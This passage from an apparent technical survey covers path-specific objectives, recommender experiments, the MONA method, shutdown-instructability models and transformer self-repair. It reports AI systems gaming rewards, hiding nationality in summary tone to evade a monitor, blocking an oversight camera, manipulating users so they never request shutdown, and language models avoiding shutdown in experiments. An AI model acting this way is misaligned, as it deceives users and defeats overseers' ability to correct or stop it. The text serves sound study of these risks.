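He also doubts that a real recommender could follow the recipe closely, because it would need an accurate model of each user's original opinions. One person's past clicks reveal little, and data pooled from many users mix opinions from before and after a post. Training on only one post per user would avoid this mixing but leave far less data.

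### The matchmaking objection

Armstrong and Gorman object that the method can fail even at its main task, removing the incentive. Their example is a mobile game whose operator matches a new player against a stronger one who carries an expensive weapon. The new player loses, concludes that the weapon decided the match, and buys it. To stop this, the designer tells the system to predict purchases as if the player's ranking of the weapons had not changed.

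The objective works in a game with a plain longsword and a flashy, expensive sword that is no better. The newcomer learns that swords are useful and how to handle them, whichever one her opponent carries. With the original ranking, she would buy the cheaper sword after either match. The system gains nothing by promoting the expensive sword or by avoiding it.

If an equally flashy mace replaces the flashy sword, a newcomer who loses to one learns something about using maces, because players handle them differently, and also comes to overrate them. The system has data on only two kinds of player. Those who know swords and have the original ranking buy the longsword, and those who know maces and have the inflated ranking buy the mace.

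The path-specific objective depends on what a third kind of player would buy, one who knows maces but has kept the original ranking. No such player appears in the data. She would buy the longsword if purchases depend on the ranking, or the mace if they depend on what she has learned. Both models fit the records perfectly, but a system that learns the second will keep promoting the mace, as if nobody had changed its objective. The copy circuit has the same problem, because the switch and the relay are always in the same position in its records.

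A few exceptions in the data may not help. As an invented example, suppose that 10 in every 1,000 players who lose to the mace keep their original ranking, and that 8 of these buy it because they like how it looks. The system would infer that 80 per cent of players with the original ranking would buy the mace, and would apply that figure to everyone. Armstrong and Gorman give the example of an artist who never notices how powerful the weapons are, and conclude that the system's behaviour becomes unpredictable.

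Tom Everitt replied that he partly agreed, since a system can still influence a variable as a side effect, especially if the variable and the utility are statistically dependent. He and his co-authors had added "instrumental" to the name of the control incentive to make this distinction clear. Armstrong answered that the danger went beyond side effects, since the system can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable. Everitt acknowledged that there might be subtleties there.

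Armstrong has the stronger argument here. In the mace example, a system with the correct model would have no reason to prefer the mace, so the manipulation returns because of an estimation error, not a side effect. But this makes the objection one against learning the objective from passive data, not against the objective itself. The operator could teach some players to use a mace without first having them lose to one, and then see what they buy.

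Holtman replied by adding an arrow to the graph to show that knowledge and ranking are connected, and proposed holding the player's knowledge at its original value too. This partly solves the problem of rare cases, presumably because every player starts with her original knowledge and ranking. But each further variable that the designer holds fixed leaves the system fewer ways to increase purchases. Holtman notes that if the aim is to weaken the system that far, it would be simpler to choose opponents at random.

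### Experiments on recommenders

Before path-specific objectives had a general definition, *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied the cruder precaution of training a system only on its immediate results. Such a system shouldn't learn to change its users to gain later clicks. The experiments show that this protection can disappear when the training method changes, even if the performance measure stays the same.

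In one test, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on its present and previous choices.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers an agent's immediate reward by 1/2 and raises its reward at the next step by 1. An agent trained only on its immediate reward should always defect, and simple learning algorithms did so. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, in which many agents learn in parallel and copies of the best 20 per cent regularly replace the worst 20 per cent. Large populations often learned to cooperate, because the selection step favours agents whose earlier actions raised their later rewards.

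Q-learning failed even without selection between agents. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time, although its training gave future rewards no weight. An agent that seldom changes its behaviour mostly cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, and defects after defecting, which earns −1/2, so Q-learning overestimates the value of cooperating. As in the matchmaking objection, a correlation led the agent to act as if it were pursuing an effect that its training was supposed to exclude.

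Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing an article always increases users' interest in its topic, and users whom the service suits come back more often. Over 20 runs, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but also changed users' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only in systems with an accuracy above 60 per cent, which suggests that less accurate ones couldn't exploit their influence on users.

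As a remedy, they rotated the systems through separate copies of the environment, so that none would benefit from the changes it had caused. This mostly worked in the simple tests but not in the recommender. When Farquhar and colleagues repeated the experiment, the rotation slowed the change in interests at first, but it also made the recommenders more accurate, and interests eventually changed more than without it.

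Farquhar and colleagues then applied a path-specific objective in the same simulation, with ten types of user and ten types of article. They protected users' interests but not their loyalty, because they considered it fair to win loyalty with good service. To choose which systems to copy during training, they scored each one as if users' interests had stayed at a baseline. Across 100 runs, all three kinds of baseline slowed the change in interests without noticeably reducing accuracy, and loyalty changed as much as before.

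Interests still changed under every version, and even a recommender that chose at random changed them somewhat. In this simulation, people always become more interested in whatever they see, so the simulation's design violates the stability requirement. An accurate recommender also shows people the same topics repeatedly, which strengthens the effect whether or not the system benefits from it.

### When influence is the only way to succeed

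Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, tested the approach in two small games. In the first, a defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It holds its position or retreats, and an opponent who sees this choice decides whether to attack. The opponent wants to attack only a weak defender. The defender gets 2 points if it is not attacked, and 1 point for holding if strong or retreating if weak.

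The defender's best policy is to hold even when weak, so that the opponent never attacks. This earns 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 on average, compared with 2.8 for the honest policy of retreating when weak. The gain of 0.1 comes from deceiving the opponent. A path-specific objective removes the arrow from the defender's choice to the opponent's. The defender's choice can then earn only the point for acting according to type, and with this objective the defender learned to be honest.

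In the second game, an adviser sees a number from 0 to 2 and reports a number to a player, who bets on what the adviser saw. The adviser usually earns points when the player is right, but one time in ten it earns more if the player bets on a particular wrong number. All its points depend on the player's bet, so when Sahbane and colleagues removed the path through the bet, every policy was equally good. The adviser learned nothing, and it neither deceived nor informed the player.

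An alternative called shielding did better, finding the best honest policy in both games. It starts with a policy known to be honest and replaces it only with better policies that pass a test for deception. The test looks at whether the agent intentionally caused the other player's decision, and whether that player held a false belief that the agent didn't share. However, the games last a single step, the other player's policy never changes, and the test checks every possible situation, which would soon become impractical in larger problems. Still, the second game shows a general limit of path-specific objectives. They can't remove deception without also removing honest persuasion, because both use the same causal path.

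### Reward hacking over several steps

A language model trained over many steps can use early steps to make it easier to score well on later ones. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call this multi-step reward hacking and try to prevent it by cutting every path that runs through later rewards. Their method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", gives each action its immediate reward plus an approval score, an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The score must not depend on what actually happens afterwards.

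An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning has an instrumental control incentive on all later states and rewards. MONA removes these incentives, though the agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action. According to the paper, scoring a recommender by its users' original opinions is a special case of MONA.

In the first of three experiments, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming task and then code to pass them. The tests earned reward for being correct, but not for covering the whole task. Over ten training runs, ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, thorough tests. Training with MONA produced a lower measured reward but better code.

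The second experiment adapted the grade predictor's problem to a language model. The model first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the rewritten text. In the artificial data, the applicant's cash flow matched the correct decision in 70 per cent of cases, and nationality matched it in all of them. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

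With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to avoid the monitor and still scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality. It had hidden the information in the tone of the summary. One application described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, and when the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the summary of the same figures became more doubtful. Across the data, changing nationality alone greatly lowered this model's score. The same change made no difference to the MONA model, which scored about as well as possible without nationality. (In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still hid it. They suspect that it was reluctant to mention nationality even before this training.)

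The third experiment took place in a grid, where an agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the task after one box, but the agent could block it with one box and then push in both. Agents that planned far enough ahead did this, but the MONA agent didn't. When the researchers made the approval score less accurate, agents needed to plan further ahead to complete the task, but within some range of planning lengths they still completed it without blocking the camera.

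In a variant of the loan experiment, the approval score depended on outcomes, because a frozen copy of the model completed each task and its result served as the score. The trained model then learned to write summaries whose tone signalled to the frozen copy which decision to make, and the hidden use of nationality returned. This could have been predicted from Farquhar, Carey and Everitt's rule about baselines, because the frozen copy's decision is an effect of the summary.

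MONA doesn't prevent single-step hacks, such as writing code that lists the expected test answers. It also prevents a system from learning good strategies that its overseer can't recognise. The paper's example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. In January 2025, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues judged the method probably unnecessary for the systems of the time, and recommended more monitoring first. But their loan experiment suggests that training against a monitor can teach a model to hide what the monitor looks for.

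### Penalising the effect instead

An impact measure penalises a system for its total effect on a variable, which means any movement away from the baseline, whatever the reason. The path-specific objective instead ignores effects that pass through the variable. The table shows both methods applied to the invented recommender. The last column gives the number of clicks a designer must deduct for each user whose opinions the posts make extreme before calm posts become the better choice.

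| Clicks | Best posts under the path-specific objective | Penalty above which calm posts are best |
|---|---|---|
| 3 − D + 4O | calm | 2 |
| 3 + D + 4O | provocative | 6 |
| 3 + D | provocative | 2 |
| 3 + D − 4O | provocative | none needed |

A large enough penalty protects users in all four versions, including those in which opinions change only as a side effect. But someone has to choose the penalty's size and decide how to measure how much opinions have changed, and the path-specific objective was meant to avoid judgements of this kind.

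The penalty also gives the system a reason to control users' opinions, as Carey warned. If the baseline is what users thought at the start, the system gains by stopping them from changing their minds for reasons of their own. Krueger and colleagues consider it better for a system to have no incentive to change preferences than to have an incentive to preserve them, because people should be free to respond to good arguments and evidence. An impact measure therefore seems preferable where side effects are likely to do harm, and a path-specific objective where the variable is stable and interfering with it would itself be objectionable.

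Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to soften the penalty by using two baselines: the user's initial preferences, and the preferences she would develop with a recommender that chose at random, which they used to approximate natural change. They trained one recommender on engagement alone and another on the sum of three scores: engagement under the user's actual preferences, and the value of the same items under each baseline. The table gives average totals for simulated users.

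| Items valued by | Trained on engagement | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Actual preferences | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| "Natural" preferences | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The first recommender moved users towards preferences that were easy to satisfy, and users ended up choosing items they would not have valued at all before. The second got about 30 per cent less engagement but kept users much closer to both baselines. Its higher sum is unsurprising, since it was trained on that sum. The two added scores resemble path-specific objectives because they hold preferences at a baseline. But users still choose items according to their changed preferences, and engagement under those preferences still counts, so the system has an incentive to influence them.

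A real company couldn't observe preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained recommenders on a model of users learned from 7,500 recorded sequences of recommendations and choices. The penalised system again scored far higher on the sum (15.52 against 3.36). But the users were still simulated, and the researchers had designed the simulation so that a recommender would benefit from changing users' preferences.

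## The shutdown button: manipulation that leaves the request rate unchanged

The recommenders in the previous section changed what their users liked. A system can also change what its users tell it to do, including whether they tell it to stop. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes a hypothetical future chatbot that is highly capable and trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. The chatbot could keep running by steering the conversation so that the user doesn't ask it to stop or, if the user does ask, by ignoring the request, for example by opening a new chat window.

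### The chatbot

The user either benefits from continuing the conversation (L = 1) or would be better off stopping (L = 0), with equal probability. The chatbot decides whether to manipulate the user (M = 1) or not (M = 0). The user then asks it to shut down (H = 0) or lets it continue (H = 1). After seeing this request, the chatbot decides whether to keep running (S = 1) or shut down (S = 0). The request and the user's utility are

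H = M XOR L

U = S(2L − 1)

A running chatbot is therefore worth +1 to a user who benefits from it and −1 to one who doesn't, and a chatbot that has shut down is worth 0. If the chatbot is obedient, so that S = H, there are four cases.

| User | Manipulation | Request | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better off continuing | no | continue | +1 |
| Better off stopping | no | stop | 0 |
| Better off continuing | yes | stop | 0 |
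| Better off stopping | yes | continue | −1 |

Half the users ask the chatbot to stop, with or without manipulation, so M has no total effect on the distribution of H. But manipulation reverses each user's choice about whether to ask, and the user's expected utility falls from +1/2 to −1/2. This has the same structure as the coin circuit, with the user's interests in place of the coin.

The effects of manipulation on requests cancel across users, but manipulation lowers every user's utility by exactly 1. Users who would have benefited lose a conversation with utility 1, and the others get a conversation with utility -1.

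### What the request rate misses

If a company randomised manipulation across its users and compared how many in each group asked the chatbot to stop, it would find no difference, however many users took part. Total running time would also be the same in both groups, because the chatbot runs in half of the conversations in each.

Recording L would reveal the effect. Among users who would be better off stopping, manipulation lowers the share who ask to stop from 100 per cent to zero, and among the others it raises the share from zero to 100 per cent. The company can't observe L, but a rough measure would be enough. If a questionnaire identified the user's real interest 80 per cent of the time (an invented figure), requests would match the questionnaire in 80 per cent of conversations without manipulation and in 20 per cent with it. Users should answer before the conversation starts, since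 a chatbot that can reverse their requests might also reverse their answers.

The request rate stays the same only if exactly half the users benefit from continuing. If 60 per cent do, manipulation raises the share who ask to stop from 40 to 60 per cent, and the loss of utility is still 1 per user. A company that expected manipulation to suppress shutdown requests might find the increase in requests reassuring.

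### What the chatbot knows

Carey and Everitt don't calculate what an obedient chatbot would gain by manipulating people, so the calculation here is an extension of their model. Suppose the chatbot gets a reward of 1 if it keeps running and 0 if it shuts down. If it can't observe L, its expected reward is 1/2 whether it manipulates everybody, nobody or a random selection of users, so it has no incentive either to manipulate or to avoid manipulating.

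If the chatbot can observe L before it acts, it can choose M = 1 − L, which gives

H = (1 − L) XOR L = 1

It manipulates only the users who would otherwise have asked it to stop. It then always keeps running, and its expected reward rises from 1/2 to 1. The observation of L is therefore material, in the sense used for the thermostat.

The average effect of manipulation on requests is zero because manipulation makes some users more willing to continue and others less. Once the chatbot can tell these users apart, it can manipulate only those who become more willing. If it guesses L correctly with probability r and acts on the guess, its expected reward is r, so even a guess that is right only 60 per cent of the time raises the reward from 0.5 to 0.6. A chatbot that gains nothing from manipulating strangers might therefore gain from it once it can remember past conversations.

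Targeted manipulation is easier to detect, because the share of users who ask to stop falls from one half to zero, or to 40 per cent with the poor guess. It also does less damage on average than manipulating everybody, because users who benefit from the chatbot still get +1 while the others get −1, so the expected utility is 0.

A chatbot that can't observe L may still gain from manipulation if some users are worth more to it than others. Suppose it earns 2 (again an invented number) from each user who would be better off stopping, because these users talk for twice as long when it keeps running. Without manipulation, the chatbot runs only for the other users and earns ½ × 1 = 0.5. If it manipulates everyone, it runs only for the users it harms and earns ½ × 2 = 1. The request rate is one half in both cases, so an unchanged request rate is not evidence that a system has no motive to manipulate.

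### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Nate Soares and colleagues introduced the term "corrigible" in 2015 for systems that tolerate or assist people's attempts to correct them and don't manipulate those people. Carey and Everitt define a related property, shutdown instructability, which has three conditions:

- Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. The system shuts down, along with any other systems it has created, whenever the user asks.
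- Vigilance: the user asks for shutdown whenever, given what she knows, she can expect to be worse off if the system carries on than if it stops. She may also ask at other times.
- Caution: E[U(S = 0)] ≥ 0, where U(S = 0) is the user's utility if an intervention shuts the system down. On average, shutting down does no harm.

Together these conditions guarantee that the user's expected utility is at least zero. If she can expect, from what she knows when she decides, that continuing will be worse than stopping, vigilance means that she asks the system to stop, and obedience means that it does. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. Her expected utility is therefore at least what it would be if the system always shut down, and caution ensures that the expected utility of always shutting down is not negative.

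The obedient chatbot that manipulates everybody violates vigilance, because users who would be better off stopping no longer ask it to. Caution rules out a different kind of system, one that would do harm by shutting down. Suppose a system has made itself so indispensable that shutting it down would leave the user 5 units worse off, while letting it continue would leave her 3 units worse off (invented figures). A vigilant user lets it continue and is harmed, even though the system would have obeyed her. In a comment on Akash's *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* (2023), Carey gives the example of a system that juggles dynamite, where switching it off would cause the disaster.

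The definition of obedience uses the do-operator because a system's records may contain no requests to obey. The chatbot that manipulates selectively never receives a shutdown request, so it has never disobeyed one, regardless of how it would respond to one. Carey and Everitt call a system weakly instructable if it is cautious, keeps the user vigilant and obeys the requests that actually occur.

The guarantee concerns only the average. The selective chatbot gives users an expected utility of 0, so it counts as "beneficial" under Carey and Everitt's definition even though it harms half of them. However, it fails the vigilance condition, which applies to each situation a user might be in.

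A system can also serve users well without obeying them. If the chatbot manipulates everyone and then does the opposite of what they ask, the two reversals cancel. It runs exactly when L = 1, and the expected utility is +1/2, the same as for a chatbot that obeys and doesn't manipulate. Suppose instead that users care only about being obeyed, gaining 1 when the chatbot does as they ask and losing 1 when it doesn't. This chatbot then gives every user −1, whereas one that is always off gives an average of 0.

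Alexander Turner suggested that people want corrigible systems because such systems don't obstruct them if their goals change. Carey and Everitt prove a version of this idea. They show that a system is obedient and keeps the user vigilant if and only if, for every change in her goals and behaviour that leaves her as vigilant as before, letting the system operate is at least as good as shutting it down. For any system that fails either condition, they construct a change of goals that makes the resulting loss arbitrarily large.

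Shutdown instructability doesn't forbid all manipulation. A system could satisfy it while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, as long as it also did something like cure cancer that left them better off overall. In his comment, Carey argues that vigilance is a better target than non-manipulation, since nobody has shown that a system that merely avoids manipulating people leaves them able to give the right instructions. He has a point, because a user may fail to ask for shutdown if nobody told her about a danger. But vigilance is much harder to achieve, because the designer has to ensure that the user knows enough.

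### Why indifference is not enough

An older approach, utility indifference, tries to remove the system's interest in the request. When the user asks it to stop, the system receives a compensating reward, calculated so that it expects to do equally well whether or not the request comes. Soares and colleagues proved that it then chooses its earlier actions to maximise

E[Rᴺ | H = 1]

where Rᴺ is the reward for its normal task. In other words, it acts as if the user were certain to let it continue.

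Causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, instead maximises

E[Rᴺ | do(H = 1)] + E[Rˢ | do(H = 0)]

where Rˢ is a reward for shutting down properly. Because interventions set H in both terms, the system gets no credit for influencing the request. This is a path-specific objective that leaves out the path from the system's early actions to the request.

Both methods remove the instrumental control incentive on H, but neither makes the chatbot safe. Suppose that manipulative conversation is slightly more engaging, so that Rᴺ = S + 0.01M, and let Rˢ be a large penalty for failing to shut down (the figures are invented). Under either method, the chatbot scores 1 if it doesn't manipulate and 1.01 if it does, so it manipulates everyone and obeys every request. The user's expected utility is −1/2, although the request rate is still one half. The chatbot manipulates users to earn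 the extra 0.01, not to change their requests, and all the harm is a side effect.

Carey and Everitt give a similar counterexample, in which manipulated users sometimes fail to request a shutdown that they want. Their positive results for the two methods rely on a "bridging assumption" that an indifferent system will leave the user vigilant, which in effect assumes that the problem in the chatbot example doesn't occur.

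Causal indifference does fix another weakness of utility indifference. Suppose the chatbot can earn an extra 1 by starting a copy of itself that nobody can shut down. Under utility indifference, it scores 2 with the copy and 1 without, so it starts the copy. Under causal indifference, it also has to consider what happens if the user asks it to stop. If the penalty for failing to shut down is k, it scores 2 − k with the copy and 1 without, so it doesn't start the copy when k is greater than 1.

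One alternative is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the system's goal is the user's own utility and it learns her values from her behaviour. In the chatbot model, such a system does equally well by obeying honest requests or by manipulating the user and doing the opposite of what she asks. But if it takes the second option and the manipulation turns out not to affect her, it will do the opposite of what she wants, and her expected utility will be −1/2. A chatbot that obeys without manipulating her gives her +1/2 whether or not manipulation would have worked. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that when people give imperfect instructions, a system that shares their goals and has a good model of their preferences can serve them better by disobeying.

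Carey and Everitt also propose training a system on its task while requiring obedience, vigilance and caution as constraints. By definition, this produces an instructable system if one is possible. However, checking vigilance and caution requires the user's true utility function, and a designer who had that could train the system to maximise it instead. They acknowledge this and suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the user or penalising actions that are hard to reverse. Even obedience requires defining shutdown, and it isn't obvious how to do that for a system that runs an electricity network.

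### Later results

The selective chatbot exploits its information about users because its goal differs from theirs. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that private information can lead a system to bypass a rational user even when both have the same goal. In its main example, a user wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and an assistant knows which version the deletion code is written for. All four combinations are equally likely. Running 2.0 code on version 1.0 crashes the system, for a payoff of -5, and switching the assistant off gives 0. The other three payoffs in this table are invented.

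| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +3 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, the user has to decide without knowing whether its code is old or new. On version 1.0 the average payoff from running the code is −1, so she switches the assistant off. On version 2.0 it is +1, so she lets it run, and the overall average is 0.5. The average rises to 1.25 if the assistant runs old code without asking and waits only when it has new code. The user then knows that the code is new whenever the assistant waits, so she can stop it on version 1.0 and allow it on version 2.0.

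In this example, bypassing the user doesn't harm her on average, but it deprives her of the chance to stop old code. Giving people more information doesn't always solve the problem, because it can make a system less likely to wait for them.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, instead builds deference into the objective. The system has five separate goals, weighted so that higher ones override lower ones. From highest to lowest, they are waiting for the user's decision, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. Finite weights are enough because the task reward is bounded. Nayebi proves that the best policy in a one-step game always waits for the user, whatever information each side has.

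He also proves that corrigibility and benefit to the user are logically independent. The chatbot that manipulates and then reverses requests benefits users without being corrigible. A system that waits for permission from a user who doesn't realise that its plan will hurt her is corrigible without benefiting her. To guarantee a benefit, Nayebi has to assume vigilance and caution, and his proof then uses Carey and Everitt's theorem. His truthfulness goal rules out lies by penalising false statements, but a chatbot could still mislead users by choosing which truths to tell. The design therefore secures obedience, but leaves open how to make sure that people know when to use the off switch.

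*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also gives shutdown priority over the task. It treats the command as an emergency stop whose value doesn't depend on what the system is doing, and requires that blocking the command always be worse than some other option. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of shutdown mechanisms, this makes the utility of complying infinitely larger than that of any task. The difference from Nayebi's finite weights matters if task rewards have no upper limit, because a large enough reward could then outweigh any finite penalty.

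Elliott Thornley's 2024 theorems explain why designers must do something special to get such behaviour. Thorstad (2026) restates the first in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Suppose an agent can make someone more or less likely to press its shutdown button, meets several fairly ordinary conditions of rational choice, and doesn't care for its own sake whether it has interfered with the button. Then it will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses it, and try to get the button pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen afterwards.

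The theorem doesn't apply when the chatbot can't observe L, because, given what the chatbot knows, manipulating a user leaves the probability of a shutdown request at one half. If the chatbot observes that L = 0, manipulation lowers that probability from 1 to 0. The chatbot needs information about the user to have the power that the theorem presupposes.

Thorstad questions whether such results support fears of an existential catastrophe. A system with several goals, for instance, might value human welfare more than its own survival, and so have good reason to accept shutdown when its actions would lead to disaster. He also thinks it may be desirable for a system to encourage shutdown then, which Thornley's version of the problem forbids. And he warns that technical solutions impose a "safety tax" by making systems less useful. These are fair objections to treating the theorems as forecasts,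 but the chatbot in the model can do harm without causing a catastrophe or having an interest in survival.

He compares a system that accepts shutdown to his dog, which wants to eat something it has found on a walk but drops it when told to. A preference that depends on the command can explain obedience, but it doesn't guarantee vigilance, since a dog with the same preference might learn to stay out of earshot.

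Thorstad is equally cautious about the experimental evidence. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, all from 2025, avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of trials. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to between 0 and 2 per cent in two of these models, but only to 72 per cent in the third, Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that explaining how to comply eliminated the resistance in the three models they tested. Thorstad concludes that a single task without serious consequences is weak evidence about catastrophes. The experiment also tested only whether the models would obey, because the researchers had fixed the shutdown in advance and the models had no user whose request they could change.

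## Language models that compensate for a removed part

The shutdown experiments treated each language model as a single agent, but researchers also study the parts inside a model, often by removing one and checking how the output changes. Sometimes a part contributes strongly to an answer, but removing it hardly changes the answer because later parts adjust their contributions to compensate. The part then has a large direct effect on the answer but a small total effect, as the weather does on the temperature inside a house with a thermostat.

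### The running sum inside a transformer

Most language models are transformers, which divide their input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represent each token as a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of attention layers and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. Attention layers move information between tokens, and each layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. MLP layers consist of neurons and process each token separately.

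Each layer takes the list as input and adds its output to it, so the list is a running sum of the layers' outputs so far. After the last layer, the model rescales the sum to a standard size and converts it into a score, or logit, for every token that could come next. Tokens with higher logits are more probable.

A component (a layer, a head or a neuron) can therefore affect a logit in two ways. Its output stays in the sum until the end, and it changes the input of every later layer, which may change what those layers add.

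*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes this compensation in Pearl's terms, with the prompt as the background factors and the model's components as the variables. A component's total effect is the change in a logit when a researcher replaces the component's output and lets the later components respond. Its direct effect is the change in that logit when the later components are kept at their normal outputs, which is the natural direct effect for a single prompt.

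Nobody can observe such a combination in a patient, but in a network a researcher can record the later components' outputs in one run and insert them in another. If the rescaling also stays fixed, the contributions to a logit add up, so there is no interaction and the direct effect is the change in the component's own contribution. Researchers usually report the contribution itself as the direct effect, so the number is positive for a component that raises the logit.

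### Gender bias and backup heads

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues applied natural effects to language models. They gave prompts such as "The nurse said that" to OpenAI's GPT-2 and divided the probability of "he" by that of "she". The ratio was 0.14 for this prompt and 13.1 when "man" replaced "nurse". To find the indirect effect through one component, they ran the "nurse" prompt but replaced that component's output with its output from the "man" prompt.

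In a related test with pairs of occupations, changing 10 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small matched the effect of changing all of them. The sum of the separate effects differed from the joint effect by at most 11.3 per cent, so the heads seemed to work largely independently.

A different task gave a different picture. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how the same small GPT-2 completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Their measure was the logit of the right name, Mary, minus that of the wrong one, John, which averaged 3.56. Three "name mover" heads had large positive direct effects on this difference. (Only other heads counted as mediators, so influence through MLP layers was part of the direct effect.)

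When Wang and colleagues removed all three at once, the difference fell by only 5 per cent. They then measured the direct effects again and found heads that now did the same job, and they called the eight with the largest effects "backup name movers". Four of these closely resembled the original heads. The other four varied in their behaviour before the removal, and one seemed to copy the subject of the sentence.

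Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout was responsible. Dropout switches off parts of the network at random during training, which gives an advantage to networks that can do without any one part.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues tested a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla, on 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on each of 15 other prompts, and measured the logit of the intact model's most likely token.

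In most cases, removing a layer did less damage than the loss of its direct contribution alone would have done, even though later layers also depend on it. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more. McGrath and colleagues named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. They also found that some late MLP layers normally lower the logit of the leading token, but lower it less when an attention layer supporting that token is missing.

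In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together made up for about 70 per cent of the drop in the logit. At layer 23 of 32, the compensation explained 92 per cent of the variance in the later layers' changes. The model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation of compensation.

Two equations show how such a response can hide a direct effect completely. Let u be the input, let x = u, and let the output be y = x + f, where f is the contribution of a later component:

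- Erasure: f = −x. The later component always cancels x, and y is 0 whether or not x is present.
- Self-repair: f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise. The later component does nothing until x is missing, then replaces it, and y is always u.

Removing x changes nothing in either case, although x has a direct effect of u. McGrath and colleagues ask which component is responsible for the answer in such cases, the one that normally produces it or the ones that would take over. They suggest that theories of actual causation might help with this question, which also arises with Lewis's two assassins.

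### How much is restored, and by what

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at single heads and ordinary text. They removed each head of the model Pythia-1B in turn, over a million tokens of its training data, and repeated the test on other models. They defined

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

For example, if a head contributes 0.5 and its removal lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

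Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was almost never complete, and for a single head it varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the logit of the correct token even rose after the head was removed. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single clear explanation.

Part of it comes from the final rescaling, in which the model divides the running sum by a number proportional to its size. Removing a head usually makes the sum smaller, so the model divides by less and every remaining contribution grows. Suppose that a token's logit is 15, that a head contributes 0.5 of this, and that removing the head makes the remaining contributions 2 per cent larger (invented figures). The change in the logit is

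0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21

More than half of the loss has disappeared, although no later head or neuron has responded. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling restores around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat the figure as a rough indication. (Elsewhere the paper describes it as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity.)

Another part of the compensation comes from neurons that partly cancel what earlier components add. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds with −0.7x, removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. A few neurons can account for much of this compensation. In Llama-7B, whose MLP layers have 11,008 neurons each, the most important neuron restored at least 10 per cent of one head's effect in over 40 per cent of cases. But the neurons that compensate vary with the prompt.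 In the smaller Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important for more than 16 per cent of the tokens examined.

### Why a ranking by total effect goes wrong

Researchers often look for the components behind a behaviour by removing components one at a time and selecting those whose removal does the most damage. In an invented example, three heads together contribute 3.9 to the logit of the right answer. A contributes most of this, B is A's backup, and C works independently of both. Removing A raises B's contribution from 0.1 to 2.8.

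| Head removed | Direct contribution lost | Gain from other heads | Fall in the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

C is the most important head by total effect. A researcher who kept only heads whose removal lowers the logit by at least 0.5 would discard A, which supplies more than three quarters of the logit. Removing A and B together lowers the logit by 3.1, but the effects of removing each alone add up to only 0.4.

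A ranking by direct effect would correctly put A first, but it would still miss B and any early components that matter only because later ones depend on them. In Chinchilla, removing early layers had large total effects but direct effects close to zero.

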